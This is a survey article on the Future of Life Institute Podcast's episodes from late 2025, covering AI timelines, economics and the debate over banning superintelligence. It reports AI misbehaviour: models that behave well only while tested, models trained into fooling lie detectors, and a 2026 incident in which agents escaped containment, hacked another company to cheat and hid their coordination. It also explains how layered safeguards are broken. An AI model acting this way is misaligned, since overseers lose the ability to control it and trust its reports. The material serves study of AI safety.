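# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, July to December 2025

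## The podcast, its host and the events of the half-year

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview programme about powerful technologies and their risks, especially those of artificial intelligence. Gus Docker hosts it. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and several colleagues founded in 2014. The podcast released eighteen episodes between 3 July and 23 December 2025, most of them about what would happen if companies built machines as capable as people, or far more capable.

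The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its purpose is to reduce catastrophic and existential risks, meaning dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or end its prospects. It lists AI first, ahead of biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It describes its work as grants for research on these risks, public education, and advocacy at the United Nations, in Washington and in Brussels. It became known in AI policy for the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, an early code of conduct for the field, and for an open letter of March 2023 calling on laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months.

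By the autumn of 2025 the campaigning had become more direct. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) led its monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, with its new public call for a conditional ban on that development. It also welcomed two laws that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just signed. Senate Bill 53 requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Senate Bill 243 requires chatbots to have better safeguards against suicide and to remind young users that they should take breaks and are not talking to a person. In the same issue FLI advertised fellowships for doctoral students and policy jobs covering Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

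The podcast therefore belongs to an organisation with a position on the show's main subject. In March 2025, Docker interviewed FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, about an essay calling for the world to build AI tools instead of autonomous general-purpose systems. No FLI staff member was a guest between July and December, so FLI's view reached listeners mainly through the choice of guests and questions.

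### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The threshold is blurred because AI abilities develop unevenly. A system may solve hard mathematical problems and still fail at something an office assistant finds trivial, so two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI. Some researchers, including Adam Gleave, prefer several thresholds to one. Gleave, whose interview on the podcast came out in October, sorts powerful AI into three tiers.

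Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. A chess program that beats every human player is still far from superintelligent, because it can only play chess. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is important to the guests' arguments. Some expect AI that does AI research to close it quickly, while others expect the need for chips, electricity or factories to slow progress.

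Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Developers train a modern model on examples and feedback, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and then test how it behaves. The training can instil goals they did not intend. An aligned system can also be harmful, since one that faithfully served a would-be dictator would count as aligned. Maya Ackerman, a computer scientist who runs the music company WaveAI, raised the concern in the Future of Life Institute's *Can Machines Be Truly Creative?* that alignment can make machines less creative.

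### How the programme works

Gus Docker hosts and directs the podcast. According to *Gus Docker*, a short staff biography from the Future of Life Institute, he took a degree course in philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen and has been involved in the Danish branch of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the world's most pressing problems.

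The Future of Life Institute lists several earlier podcast series, including the *AI Alignment Podcast*, which ran from 2018 to 2020, 27 episodes on climate change in the autumn of 2019, and eight episodes in 2023 about what the world might be like in 2045. The present programme has one guest per episode. The eighteen episodes of the half-year total nearly 25 hours, with a median length of 78 minutes. The shortest, with the journalist Parmy Olson, lasts 46 minutes, and the longest, with the philosopher William MacAskill, lasts just over two hours.

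The podcast is listed on its website as weekly, but the gap between episodes averaged ten days and ranged from six to fifteen. FLI publishes each episode as video and audio, with show notes containing a one-paragraph summary, some links and a list of chapters with starting times.

In half of the eighteen cases, the notes link to a specific work by the guest, whether a book, a paper, a series of essays or a set of scenarios. Much of the talk therefore consists of an author explaining a text, with Docker asking the questions and no second guest to object. Guests in different episodes do disagree with each other. On 18 September, Nate Soares called for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Fifteen days later, the feed carried an episode with Gleave, whose outlook The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* described as "cautiously optimistic".

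The Gleave interview came from *The Cognitive Revolution*, Nathan Labenz's podcast, and Docker did not conduct it. FLI's newsletter listed it among his conversations, but the episode's page, Future of Life Institute's *Can Defense in Depth Work for AI?* (2025), identifies it as a cross-post. *The Cognitive Revolution* also re-ran Docker's interview with Tom Davidson in August, as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), and later his interview with Luke Drago.

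Audience figures are incomplete. The episode *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)* had about 4,500 plays on Zencastr three weeks after its release, but Zencastr is only one of the services that carry the podcast, so this count is a poor guide to the total. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter, which announces new episodes, had more than 60,000 subscribers that autumn.

The dates and subjects below follow the show notes of the Future of Life Institute. Affiliations are those of 2025.

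| Date (2025) | Guest | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project; formerly OpenAI | How far AI could speed up AI research |
| 11 July | Anders Sandberg | Mimir Center | Markets, minds and governments after superintelligence |
| 17 July | Tom Davidson | Forethought | Seizing power with the help of AI |
| 31 July | Calum Chace | Conscium | Automation and a world without jobs |
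| 15 August | Benjamin Todd | 80,000 Hours | Reasoning models; preparing for AGI |
| 22 August | Esben Kran | Apart Research | Securing society against advanced AI |
| 1 September | Basil Halperin | University of Virginia | What interest rates reveal about AI timelines |
| 10 September | Luke Drago | Workshop Labs | Why AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people |
| 18 September | Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | The case against building superintelligence |
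| 26 September | Beatrice Erkers | Foresight Institute | Two alternatives to the race for AGI |
| 3 October | Adam Gleave (cross-post) | FAR.AI | Layering imperfect safeguards |
| 14 October | Parmy Olson | Bloomberg | How research laboratories became product companies |
| 24 October | Maya Ackerman | WaveAI; Santa Clara University | Creativity in people and machines |
| 7 November | Karl Koch | AI Whistleblower Initiative | Protection for insiders who report risks |
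| 14 November | William MacAskill | Forethought | Making the long-run future better |
| 27 November | Tyler Johnston | The Midas Project | Transparency; OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics |
| 12 December | Steven Adler | Independent writer; formerly OpenAI | Racing between companies; limits of safety tests |
| 23 December | David Duvenaud | University of Toronto | Losing human influence without a takeover |

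Episodes from July to September were mostly about forecasts of how fast AI would improve, how it would affect work and growth, and whether it would end in disaster. The focus later shifted to AI companies. Four of the six episodes between 14 October and 12 December covered how these companies behave, treat their critics or compete with one another.

### Who was invited, and who was not

Eleven of the eighteen guests worked mainly for a nonprofit or had founded one. Seven of them are mainly researchers or head research groups: Kokotajlo, Sandberg, Davidson, Kran, Soares, Gleave and MacAskill. The other four do more practical work. Todd co-founded a career advice service, Erkers runs a programme on hopeful futures, Koch supports whistleblowers, and Johnston runs a watchdog that investigates AI companies.

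The remaining seven have varied backgrounds. Halperin, an economist, and Duvenaud, a computer scientist, are university professors. Chace, Drago and Ackerman each co-founded a company, though Ackerman also teaches at a university and Chace is best known for his book *The Economic Singularity*. Olson is the only journalist. Adler worked on safety at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and now writes independently. Kokotajlo also used to work at OpenAI, as Rodriguez noted when she interviewed him for a different podcast that September.

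No guest on the list then worked for a company that trains the most advanced models, and none was a minister, legislator or regulator. None came from a Chinese institution, although much talk of an AI race is about competition with China. None of this was a fixed rule. In March 2025 the feed carried an interview, also borrowed from Labenz's programme, with Nicholas Carlini, then a security researcher at Google DeepMind. In January 2026 Docker spoke to Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body. But during the half-year, Johnston and Adler could criticise OpenAI at length, and no later guest could respond on the company's behalf.

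The guests are also more closely connected than their job titles suggest. Davidson and MacAskill work at the same small research organisation. MacAskill and Todd founded 80,000 Hours together, and MacAskill helped to start the effective altruism movement, in which Docker is active. A worry shared by several guests is therefore weaker evidence than if the same number of strangers had reached it separately. The selection probably favours people who expect AI to be transformative, since someone who thinks it an ordinary technology has less reason to write a book or found an institute about its dangers. The guests' disagreements are more informative, because a common background cannot explain them.

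### Two government policies from July 2025

Two large pieces of AI policy came out within two weeks of each other in July 2025. No episode in the half-year was about either of them, and neither is named in any episode title or show notes from that period.

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July. The Code is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, with chapters on transparency and copyright for every company that supplies general-purpose models and a chapter on safety and security for the few whose models pose the most serious risks. FLI had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose systems while it was being drafted. Signing the Code is still optional in late 2026, but the Act's duties are mandatory, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines.

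The White House followed on 23 July with *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than ninety federal measures for removing regulation, building data centres and power supply, and spreading American AI abroad. It provides for government testing of the most advanced models for national-security risks, but sets no limit on how capable a system may become. FLI had sent the administration recommendations that spring, including protection against losing control of AI systems. The plan is executive policy, not a statute, so a president can withdraw it. It also opposes burdensome state AI laws, and in December 2025 an executive order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

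Guests may well have touched on either document in passing, and regulation did come up. The chapter lists show roughly how much. Olson's conversation has a two-minute chapter on the role of regulators, Todd's has about six minutes on regulation and keeping humans involved in decisions, and Johnston's has nearly eight on pricing risk and regulation. Soares and Adler gave more time to rules that did not yet exist. Soares discussed an international ban, and Adler discussed the audits and agreements that might have to come before anyone trains a superintelligent model.

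## How soon AI will transform the economy

Most guests who talked about the economy expected AI to transform it. They disagreed about whether this would take a few years or much longer, and about what might slow it down: a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time it takes to build factories or for people to change how they work.

### AI that does AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo expects the change to begin inside the AI companies. In April 2025 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story meant as their best guess about the next few years. In the story, a company builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of its best programmers. The company sets many copies to work on AI research, which speeds up and produces AI that is even better at research. Researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" for the very fast progress that could result. In *Takeoff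 Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) took March 2027 as the date of the superhuman coder and put superintelligence about a year later, with wide margins of error.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kokotajlo explained how his group arrived at that year. They imagined human researchers working without AI and with a fixed stock of chips, guessed how long each step would take, and divided that time by the speed-up from AI. A superhuman coder makes research about 5 times as fast as humans alone, an AI that matches the best human researchers makes it about 25 times as fast, and higher levels of superintelligence make it up to about 2,000 times as fast.

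The group guessed that humans would need 19 years to get from an AI as good as the best researchers to one far better than any of them, and another 95 years to get from there to superintelligence. Kokotajlo recalled the last step taking a month or two in the forecast, which implies an average speed-up of 570 to 1,140 times. Each line of improvement eventually runs out, and the AI researchers would reach that point in weeks instead of decades, so the speed-up does not mean that AI models become hundreds of times more efficient.

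Kokotajlo said that these numbers are guesses, and that the year could turn out to be five times shorter or several times longer. Docker asked whether a chip shortage would delay progress. Kokotajlo pointed to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was small and learned from little data, as proof that far better methods could run on the chips companies already have. But an example showing that such methods exist is little evidence that AI researchers could find them within months.

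Outsiders might see little of this. Companies keep their research secret by default, and if progress were very fast they would have a reason to stop selling their best models, since they could use the same chips for more research instead. They would also train the models in research skills before teaching them law or therapy. Kokotajlo therefore expects the economy to look much the same as today until superintelligence exists, and then to change abruptly as new systems build their own mines, laboratories and robot factories. If the process took two months, he said, the president might not know that AI had automated the research until it was over.

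His record as a forecaster is good but not perfect. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, he anticipated much of the progress in language models but expected social media to split into political camps faster than it did. He concluded that people may be slow to do something even when it is possible and they have a reason to do it. The same caution applies to *AI 2027*, in which companies act on their incentives almost at once.

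### Chips, robots and physical limits

In *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, Todd gave a more conditional version of the argument. He began with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier models made too many mistakes for this to work well. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting through twenty steps without an error. Around 2024, models became reliable enough to reach a fair number of correct answers, and developers could then train them by rewarding the steps that led to those answers.

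This training works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It works less well for novels or business strategy. That may limit the immediate effect on the economy, since few jobs consist of hard mathematics. But AI research depends heavily on programming and mathematics, so the models may improve fastest at the skills needed to build better models.

Todd described three feedback loops that could follow. In the first, AI improves algorithms. He cited estimates that by the later 2020s the world's chips could run the equivalent of 1 million to 100 million human researchers. But researchers need chips for experiments, and the number of chips would not grow as fast. For the loop to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to more than double the efficiency of the algorithms, and it is unclear from past data whether it does. Todd put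 the odds of this at about fifty-fifty. If the loop did work, he thought three years of progress in one year was plausible. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, so three years of progress would let the same chips run 27 times as many copies of a model.

In the second loop, AI can help design chips, and factories can make more of them. Todd thought the evidence for this loop was stronger, because doubling the inputs to the semiconductor industry has historically much more than doubled the computing power it produces. The loop would also be slower, since each generation of chips takes time to manufacture and ship.

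The third loop is robots that build more robots and factories. The economics is simplest here because doubling the number of workers and factories roughly doubles output. Todd estimated that carmakers could make about a billion robots a year by converting a third to a half of their capacity. A humanoid robot cost around $100,000 when he spoke. If the price fell by 20% with each doubling of production, as solar panel prices did, ten doublings would bring it to about $10,000. Todd thought it might eventually reach a couple of thousand dollars, because a robot contains about a tenth as much material as a car.

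Todd's figure of about $0.20 an hour assumes a robot that costs $2,000. Spread over two or three years of continuous work, that price comes to 8 to 11 cents an hour. Maintenance might add the same again, and electricity about 3 cents. A $10,000 robot would cost several times as much per hour. The estimate also assumes the robot can do the work, and Todd thought software was still the main obstacle to that, along with precise motors and a hand sensitive enough to hold an egg.

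Todd expected the present pace to become hard to sustain between about 2028 and 2032. A leading training run in 2028 might cost $10 billion to $30 billion, and the one after it more than $100 billion. By then AI would be using nearly all the most advanced production lines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, so further growth would need new factories. Data centres would be using about 4% of American electricity, and another tenfold increase would raise that to 40%. He concluded that an intelligence explosion will probably begin within about seven years or else take much longer.

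Even a superintelligence would face physical limits. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, considered what a superintelligence built in 2030 could achieve by 2040. A data centre takes years to plan, approve and build, and a cargo ship would not sail faster just because a superintelligence ordered the cargo. Waste heat is another limit. If humanity used 100 times as much energy as it does now, the heat would warm the Earth by about one degree, even with no carbon emissions. Todd's robot economy could reach that level of energy use quickly, since output that doubles every year grows a hundredfold in under seven years. One degree of warming would not stop such an economy, but it would make growth on Earth more costly, and Sandberg expects data centres to move into orbit in the long run.

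### What interest rates show

The economist Basil Halperin proposed using real interest rates (rates after inflation) to test these forecasts without having to settle arguments about chips or algorithms. People who expect to be far richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save. If enough investors expected explosive growth or extinction, they would save less and borrow more, which would push real interest rates up.

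Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*, an essay they later turned into an academic paper. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all available information. They noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time, they concluded, or markets were badly underestimating it. The reasoning rests on a standard formula:

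real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of death

Impatience is how strongly people prefer having something now to having it next year. Aversion to uneven consumption is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they grow richer.

If, for example, impatience is 1%, aversion is 1, growth is 2% and the risk of death is small enough to ignore, the real rate is 3%. It rises to 31% if investors expect growth of 30%, and to 13% if they expect ordinary growth but a 10% chance of extinction every year. A 30-year bond reflects the average over its life, so its rate would rise to about 12% even if 30% growth began only after twenty ordinary years. Halperin uses growth of 30% as his threshold for transformative AI. That is about ten times the present growth rate, and incomes would double roughly every two and a half years.

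Rates in 2025 were far from these levels. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin said that long-term real rates in rich countries had been negative in 2020 and 2021 and had since risen by two to three percentage points. He thought they had probably risen because central banks were fighting inflation. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, he discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

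Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. The prospects of AI that serves its owners and of AI that kills everyone both push interest rates up, but they push share prices in opposite directions, because the first might raise profits and the second would end them.

One of Docker's objections was that AGI could be developed in secret. Halperin agreed that if ten people built AGI in a basement and told nobody, prices would not move. But he thought leaks were more likely, and cited research on coups the CIA organised during the Cold War, which found that shares in companies that stood to gain rose before the coup attempts. The publication of *AI 2027* also weakens secrecy as a defence of its forecast. A company could hide the moment when its AI took over the research, but any investor who found the forecast convincing could have acted on it.

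Investors may not have absorbed the idea yet. Halperin said very few people in finance were thinking about transformative AI in 2022 or 2023. By 2025 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects interest rates to rise, was running a fund of about $1.5 billion, but banks had on average hardly changed their ten-year growth forecasts. Halperin replied that prices depend on the traders most willing to bet, who are often better informed than the average. He accepted that markets are worse at pricing distant events, because a bet that takes decades to pay off ties up money that could earn more elsewhere. The test is therefore most useful against the shortest timelines.

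Halperin took the objection about new goods more seriously. If AI will soon produce drugs that add decades to life, people might save to buy them, and their saving would hold interest rates down. He credited the argument to the economist Phil Trammell, who gives the example of a member of Genghis Khan's horde with an extra dollar and little to buy except another horse. Halperin replied that across about 60 countries, faster growth has gone with higher interest rates, even though growth has always brought new goods. He added that in a boom, people might be rich enough to buy the drugs without saving. The first reply depends on AI resembling earlier growth, and he admitted it might not.

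If workers save more because they expect AI to take their jobs, that could hold interest rates down in the same way. He counted this among the best arguments against his thesis too.

Halperin is more optimistic about AI than the markets are, and now spends at least half his working time on the economics of AI. Low interest rates made him doubt *AI 2027* more, but he did not think they refuted it. They are good evidence that few investors with large sums at stake expected an explosion soon, but weaker evidence that those investors were right.

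### Jobs and the pace of adoption

An AI can score well in exams and still change a workplace slowly. Halperin described a Microsoft experiment in which employees who received an AI assistant spent much less time on email but just as long in meetings. Factories similarly took decades to reorganise their work around electricity. An AI that could join a company as a remote employee might avoid most of this delay, because its colleagues would not have to change how they worked.

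Calum Chace was more concerned with where automation will lead than with how fast it will happen. In the Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, he compared people to the working horses of America, whose number peaked at 22.5 million in 1915. Engines replaced them, and about 2 million horses remain. Economists usually reply that the amount of work is not fixed, because when machines take over some tasks, people want new things and new jobs appear. Chace accepted this, but pointed out that the new jobs need not go to humans. If machines can do every paid task better and more cheaply, they will do the new jobs too.

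Chace's argument holds if machines can do everything. Even then, people might find some paid work while machines were scarce, but nobody could live on a wage of $0.20 an hour, Todd's figure. Chace gave no date, and his 1980 article predicting that AI would automate work within a few years was too early.

### How the forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. When the AI 2027 scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* noted that his median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. On the podcast in July 2025, he said 2028 or perhaps 2029. His group later adopted a slightly different milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1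 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview recorded that July, gave his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Some of its predictions had failed. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and AI was less prominent than they had expected in the public opinion survey they tracked. They were grading their own forecast and acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views when choosing the numbers for their model.

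Kokotajlo's simplest calculation starts from how much AI speeds up programming at the leading companies. He estimated that AI made it 2 times as fast, and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20 times. The gain over unaided work would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, it would reach that level in the spring of 2028. The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated a speed-up of about 4 times in an internal survey in April 2026, while the research group METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study that it thought had underestimated the effect.

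The speed-up for research as a whole is probably smaller. Kokotajlo also drew on a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI multiplied the labour going into AI research by about 1.7. Progress would speed up by less than that, since researchers also need chips for their experiments. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that reality was much further behind *AI 2027* on this measure than on most others, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

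The forecast also depends on AI having research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the AI model Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers can be checked. In response, Lifland assumed that research taste would improve slightly faster as models grow more capable, while Kokotajlo kept his estimate because it was already higher. The training Todd described is also suited to checkable tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about research where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like.

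## Whether superintelligence should be built

If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, it matters whether anyone could control it. Nate Soares thinks nobody could, and wants governments to forbid building it. Other guests would continue building AI under certain conditions. They disagree with Soares mainly about whether engineers can learn to make such systems safe by testing them and fixing what goes wrong.

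### Soares's case for a ban

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to align very capable AI. He and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, two days before his interview came out. He defends a slightly weaker claim than the title. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that everyone's death was the "most likely outcome" of building superintelligence. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said the danger applied to AI built with anything like present methods and understanding.

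In *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*, Soares starts from the premise that AI systems are "grown not crafted". Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and nobody can yet reliably work out the model's goals from those numbers. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured people who ate energy-rich food and so produced a taste for sweetness. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste without the calories. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise pursue something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

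Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, has seen training produce unintended behavior. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when his team trained a model to hide its abilities for an experiment, it began referring to itself as "Stein", a name that did not appear in the training data. But Gleave also said that fairly simple safety training had worked surprisingly well, and he doubted that a model's initial training would give it a single coherent objective. Even a model with flawed goals would not necessarily kill for them. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a powerful enough AI would seek energy and materials for almost any goal, and would take them from people.

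Soares also argues that intelligence may have thresholds. Human and chimpanzee brains are built much alike, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If a small improvement could push an AI past a similar threshold, tests on the version before it would reveal little about the version after. Gleave expects more uneven progress, because AI improves faster at programming than at long, vaguely defined work such as starting a business. His median estimate for AI that could do everything a medium-sized company does was about 14 years, which would leave time to learn from many intermediate systems. If Kokotajlo's forecast is closer to the truth, the steps could be just as gradual but take only about a year in total.

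The argument depends mostly on the premise that people would get only one try. Engineers made aircraft safe by investigating crashes and changing the design. A superintelligence that did not want people to change it could stop them, so they would have no chance to fix it after the first serious failure. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot reach after launch.

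Gleave's best answer is that developers can train a copy of a model to work against them. If the copy gets past their checks, they know the checks are too weak, even if they cannot tell whether the original is honest. This approach doesn't require a dangerous AI to give itself away, but it does require developers to run the exercise before the model is able to escape, and the copy to try as hard as a truly hostile AI would.

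Soares uses computer security to explain why good engineers may still fail. A program can work for every ordinary user and still have a flaw that an attacker finds by looking for it. Soares thinks alignment would be harder because the AI being tested might itself look for flaws. Gleave draws a more hopeful lesson from the same field. Strong cryptography has long existed, and most leaks come from mistakes in using it. Care can prevent these mistakes, but Gleave thinks AI companies are moving faster and cutting more corners than people in security do.

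Soares concludes from these premises that governments should ban research towards superintelligence everywhere. His book suggests international monitoring of any group of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) set out a treaty based on research at Soares's institute. An international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Scher acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

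Jim Rutt, another podcaster who interviewed Soares, compared the treaty with a ban on enriching uranium and tentatively called it a mistake. Unlike the number of chips needed for AI, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Todd gave, a fixed allowance of chips will do the work of 243 times as many after five years. A treaty that limited only chips would soon stop working, so the limits on research are essential, though they are the hardest part to police.

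The case for a ban does not require certainty. On The Great Simplification in December 2025, Soares compared AI companies to an airline whose plane has no landing gear and whose staff give themselves an 80% chance of building it in flight. Someone who gave each of his three premises, about unchosen goals, thresholds and retries, an 80% chance of being true and treated them as independent would put the chance of all three holding at about 51%. That is far short of the certainty in the book's title, but no passenger would accept either that risk or the airline's 20%. The analogy leaves out any cures and wealth that a ban would delay, and the possibility that someone else builds superintelligence anyway.

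### Competition and safety work

Steven Adler's episode of 12 December is about that last problem. Safety work takes staff, chips and time. A company that delays a model for more testing bears all the losses from the delay, while a rival can use the time to take its customers. Each company may therefore cut its testing even if all of them would prefer that none did.

Gleave said companies could see from the trend that their models would soon be able to help with dangerous tasks, but did little until a model was nearly ready for release, and then rushed to train a filter. He called this "just-in-time safety". He also saw little willingness to accept a slower or less capable model in exchange for a more reliable one.

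More testing would not solve everything, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and its developers may then trust it more than they should. The Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety* lists a ten-minute chapter on models that outsmart safety tests.

The international rules and audits that Adler discussed would apply before training begins, which matters because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer uses it. There would be no model to test yet, so an audit would have to examine the company's security, its plans for testing during training and its authority to stop. International rules would also make caution less of a disadvantage, since rivals would face the same delay. But auditors need a standard, and if Soares is right that nobody knows what a safe plan for superintelligence would contain, a strict audit would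 amount to a ban for now.

### Several imperfect safeguards

Gleave's alternative is defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards together so that one catches what another misses. A company might filter users' requests and the model's answers, and monitor the model's written reasoning. Suppose an attack gets past each safeguard 1% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, the attack gets past all three once in a million attempts, and would get past five once in ten billion.

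Gleave compared the layers to the digits of a PIN. A three-digit code is easy to guess, while a twelve-digit code is very hard because it could take up to a trillion guesses. But an attacker who can find out which digit was wrong needs at most ten guesses per digit, or 120 in all.

Gleave's team found the same weakness in real AI systems, in work with the British government's AI Security Institute. When the first filter blocked a request, the system refused immediately, so an attacker could tell which safeguard to work on. Companies also tend to build several filters from the same model, so a trick that gets past one often gets past the rest. Labenz, the interviewer, cited the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects all the layers to fail together against an AI clever enough to wait until it could win. Gleave's team had broken the defences of leading models, including Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's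 GPT-5, but he blamed poor implementation more than the method.

How well the layers would hold against an AI depends on its situation. A model that gets one attempt, remembers nothing afterwards and cannot communicate with its copies is in a weak position. Developers can run it again from a slightly different starting point and compare the results, much as police question suspects in separate rooms. Gleave was much less confident that the layers would hold if a company let thousands of agents run any code in a closed environment and used an AI filter to check the output.

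He would also train models to be less deceptive, since people could ask an honest AI what it was trying to do. FAR.AI trained models against lie detectors, which are other AI models that judge whether an answer is deceptive. With the right settings, deception fell sharply, and early results suggested that larger lie detectors were more accurate. With other settings, the model learned to fool the detector, which is worse than no training because the problem only seems to have gone away.

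Gleave and Soares disagree here on an empirical question, whether training bad behaviour out of a model stops the behaviour or makes the model better at hiding it. Gleave thought careful engineering could usually stop it, provided developers kept some tests that they never used in training. He still saw a small but real chance that an unexpected behaviour would appear too suddenly for trial and error to work.

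Gleave was also unsure whether the approach would remain safe once AI surpassed people, who could then no longer judge much of what it did. He expected it to stay safe up to human level and "probably a little bit beyond", while Soares's argument is about systems far beyond that. They therefore disagree more about AI research over the next few years than about superintelligence itself, and Gleave's evidence does not support building it.

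In 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

This resembles the arrangement Gleave had trusted least. A year earlier he had seen no sign that AI systems were inclined to collude against people. He had also thought it would probably take five to seven years before agents could carry out a whole cyberattack as well as the best human testers, though he did not rule out two or three. The break-in makes five to seven years look too long, though it does not prove that agents have reached that standard.

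The incident supports Gleave's view in that people found out, and the agents were not capable enough to prevent a response. Trial and repair depends on this kind of early warning. The agents were also trying to get answers to a task, and nothing in the account suggests they were seeking power. But the incident cannot show whether any repairs OpenAI made afterwards would work in a system much more capable than its supervisors.

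### Tools and decentralised defence

In *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)*, Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, discussed two alternatives to the default race towards AGI. Both come from a set of scenarios called AI Pathways.

One is tool AI, which prioritizes human oversight and democratic control. Such a tool might predict how a drug will behave, while a scientist decides what to do with the prediction. Gleave also saw little danger of losing control of these systems, because they do not act autonomously, although people could misuse them. Tool AI is compatible with Soares's ban on superintelligence. Its weakness is that a company that lets AI act without waiting for approval may work faster than one that does not, so tools may need legal protection from competition.

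The other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised or defensive acceleration. Its supporters want many groups to develop technologies that favour defenders, such as better software security or early detection of epidemics. This avoids putting one company or government in charge of AI. But the more widely powerful AI spreads, the harder it is to stop any one owner from misusing it or building something more dangerous.

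Erkers and Docker discussed how the two pathways might be combined. For example, limits on autonomy could apply to the most capable systems while many groups worked on defence. Someone would still have to decide which systems are too capable, and there would have to be some way to make every country respect that decision. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's head, made the case for tools again in May 2026. In the institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements*, he called for liability, limits on access and international cooperation to support them.

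Esben Kran of Apart Research, an AI safety group, proposed building security into society's infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *AGI Security* (2025) has chapters on self-improving malware, safe ways for AI agents to communicate, and why private companies underinvest in security. One of Kran's examples was the internet company Cloudflare's "agent labyrinth", which leads unwelcome bots into a maze of decoy pages. Measures like this would help against criminals and AI of roughly human ability, but they need time to spread. The chapter list includes the risk of a fast takeoff, which would leave very little time.

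### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The preamble lists the dangers that worry the statement's supporters, from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction.

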